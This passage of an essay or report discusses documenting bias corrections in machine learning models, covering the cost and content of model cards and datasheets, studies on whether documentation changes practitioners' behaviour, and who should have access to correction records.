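*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the few figures on how long documentation takes. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed model cards for 42 models. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

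A record of a correction usually takes longer, because it needs results for each group before and after the change. If testing and writing take 40 hours, that is about 2% of a year's work for a developer working alone, and 0.002% for a company with a thousand engineers. The larger company may make more corrections, but probably not a thousand times as many, so the burden falls mostly on small developers.

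Much of that time goes into testing, which the developer should do even if it never writes anything down. Software can automatically record dates, versions and scores, and can estimate the emissions from a training run. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections in model cards appeared to come from the templates of model-building software. But software can't supply the reasons for a decision, such as why a team preferred equal selection rates to equal error rates.

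Requiring the same documentation from a student who shares a free model and a company that screens millions of applicants would be hard to justify. For a small developer, a sensible minimum is a few sentences on the correction's target, what was changed and the results, written on the day of the change.

### What documentation contains in practice

The arguments for documentation assume that developers will write useful records and that somebody will read them. Researchers know much more about what developers write than about whether anyone reads it.

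Model cards have become more common, but most are short. Liang and colleagues found them on 44% of Hugging Face models in 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share at 67%. The median card in the later survey was 238 words long. A card of that length containing only the minimum record would have about 30 words for each of the eight entries.

Developers devote little of this documentation to bias. In the earlier survey, 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards. For the 100 most-downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethics guidelines with earlier surveys and ten model cards, and found that developers mainly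 document what a model can do and how reliable it is, and tend to overlook fairness.

Chae and colleagues found that 183 of the 500 models in their study had a card with at least one keyword related to harmful bias or overly uniform outputs. This count probably overstates how many cards contain useful information, since a keyword can appear in a general warning. They also found that safety sections often contain disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without describing a test or an observed failure.

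### Whether documentation changes what people do

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular four-fifths. The popular models had longer model cards with more code examples. Good cards may attract users, but larger teams may also make better models and write longer cards. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and how much its card contained about safety and governance. The two results are compatible, because all 500 models in Chae and colleagues' study were already popular, and a card can be long and full of code examples without mentioning bias.

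Liang and colleagues ran a better test by adding the 42 new cards, in two batches, to models that had no card or only a very short one. They compared these models with 92 similar ones. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in the batch of 16 models. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the evidence is mixed at best. It also covers only downloads, and people can download a model without reading its card, or read about a bias without doing anything about it.

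Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, came closer to measuring what people do. She gave 23 engineers photographs of mostly white people and mostly men, and asked them to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops while thinking aloud. She also gave a datasheet to eleven of them, chosen at random, and ten of the eleven read at least some of it. Seven of the eleven raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve who had no datasheet.

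That is encouraging, but the groups were small. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The datasheet also stated outright that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so engineers didn't have to work this out. One engineer was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, guessing that somebody had already raised the concerns. The exercise ended with a plan, so it doesn't show what the engineers would have built.

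Writing documentation doesn't necessarily make people think about bias. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer the datasheet questions about data they had recently used. The practitioners found documentation useful for tasks such as introducing colleagues to a dataset. But they prioritized whether they had approval to use the data over what might go wrong if they used it, and they didn't connect the questions with the responsible use of AI. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts and guidance on how features of a dataset can cause harm.

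The length of a document matters, at least in experiments. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, asked 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Those who used a short card finished faster and wrote better emails than those who used a full report. The study didn't test whether having documentation is better than having none, and the participants made no real decisions about a system.

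Practitioners may want more detail than the public does. In a pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a structured card to the original documentation, and 15 of 23 chose one of the higher levels of detail. The paper cautions that these preferences are not definitive evidence of better work.

None of these experiments tested the effect of documenting a bias correction. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give twenty teams the same corrected model, tell ten of them about the correction, and count how many in each group corrected the bias again.

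### Showing the bias instead of removing it

Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023), in *Data Bias Management*, object to the corrections themselves because people can correct a biased dataset in several ways, and whoever picks one adds their own bias. They propose that developers identify and measure the bias, store information about it, show that information to users and let them decide what to do.

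Their example is an image search for "nurse". The search engine would show the user that 870 of the first 1,000 results are of women, and that women make up 89% of the country's nurses according to official figures. The user could then keep the results or ask for a balanced set. If the search engine instead showed equal numbers of men and women without disclosing the adjustment, someone researching the profession might conclude that nursing has no gender imbalance.

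This is a good argument against hidden corrections in a search engine, where the user can look at both versions. It works less well for a tool that makes decisions about other people. A hiring tool's user is the employer, so letting users choose would give employers control over a bias that harms applicants. In the hospital program, staff could have read a note that Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested, but someone would still have had to decide which patients to enrol.

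Even the search engine has to show some results before the user chooses. Leaving the ranking alone is a decision, and so is comparing the results with one country's workforce in one year. Demartini and colleagues recognise some of these difficulties, noting that evidence of discrimination may distress some users and that the right adjustment varies between cultures.

Their proposal would also require documentation, because it includes telling users about any fairness policy already applied, and the developer has to know what that policy was. A search engine that can show both versions of its results could use this record to label them and let users switch between them on the results page. If a system has to produce a single decision, the developer has to use the record to explain a choice that the affected person couldn't make.

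### Who had power over the data

Miceli and colleagues argue that records about bias can leave out the most important facts. A datasheet may list the racial categories in a dataset without explaining who chose them or how a worker decided which category a face belonged to. Readers may then take the categories for granted.

The standard forms also tend to distinguish the people who make a dataset from those who use it. In commercial work, the client who will use the dataset often writes the instructions the makers follow. Miceli and colleagues interviewed data workers in Argentina who earned about $1.80 an hour, and Venezuelans who depended on online labelling platforms for their income. A worker who questions an instruction risks losing access to the platform. If such a worker follows a client's biased instruction, it is misleading to record the result as "annotator bias".

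The minimum record partly addresses this criticism by naming who chose the target. For a correction to labels, a developer could also record who commissioned the original labels, what instructions the workers received and whether they could challenge them. These details would often change the diagnosis. If the client told assessors to prefer candidates without career breaks, retraining the assessors won't help women who took time off to have children, but changing the instruction might.

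More detailed documentation also has drawbacks. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that companies see documentation as slow and expensive, and that workers may be afraid to criticise their clients in the documentation. A record that quotes a worker's complaint could get the worker dismissed, so the developer would have to leave out names and sometimes places.

Documenting a correction also leaves some questions open. Miceli and colleagues ask whether more accurate face recognition would make it easier for police to mistreat Black people, which can't be determined from before-and-after error rates. Balayn and Gürses want anyone who evaluates a system for discrimination to examine its purpose as well as its bias. They also warn against increasing surveillance of minorities to correct bias, which would be a risk if developers collected more data on race just to complete their records. These are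 good reasons not to treat a complete record as proof that a system is acceptable, but the record is still just as useful to someone who wants to challenge the system.

### Who should see the record

Partnership on AI advises developers to decide which information is appropriate to share with whom. There are four main arrangements, which developers can combine.

| Arrangement | Objections it meets | What it leaves unsolved |
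|---|---|---|
| Private record | Trade secrets, gaming and, unless it leaks, political attack | Stacked corrections by other companies; outsiders can't contest the target; courts can still demand it |
| Access for auditors or regulators | Most concerns about trade secrets and gaming | The public depends on the auditor; other developers may still lack the information |
| Public summary | Trade secrets and gaming, if it leaves out code and test questions | Political attack and some legal risk; too little detail to repeat the correction |
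| Full publication | None directly, though it gives outsiders the most to check | Trade secrets, gaming, privacy, political attack and legal risk |

Keeping a private record of corrections costs the least and is enough for a company to trace its own errors. It avoids the objections to publicity but not the employment-law objection, because a court can still order the company to hand over an unpublished document.

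Giving auditors access lets an independent party repeat the correction without revealing the code to competitors. This works only if the auditor can also see the uncorrected version and the company can't choose a lenient auditor. A regulator's access doesn't help a firm that buys a model and wants to avoid correcting it twice. The supplier should give that firm the target, the change and the results under a confidentiality agreement. With those three entries, the software company in the example would have known to delete its old weights.

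A public summary is the minimum disclosure that lets affected groups contest a target. It can be short, which fits the evidence from Bogucka and colleagues, and it can leave out anything that would help competitors or people trying to cheat the system. For a hiring tool, two sentences might be enough: "We adjusted the training data so that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of selection. In our tests, the tool missed 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women, compared with 10% and 50% before the adjustment." Such a summary still exposes the company to political criticism, as would any other way of informing the public.

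Full publication makes most sense for academic work and for models that anyone can download. Developers of downloadable models have already released the weights, and other people will build on the models without signing a contract, so the developers can't warn them privately. They should still remove personal information and could withhold some test questions. For a commercial hiring tool, full publication would also reveal the code, the clues the tool uses and the test questions. An applicant rarely needs these to dispute the target, but a competitor or a cheat could use them immediately.
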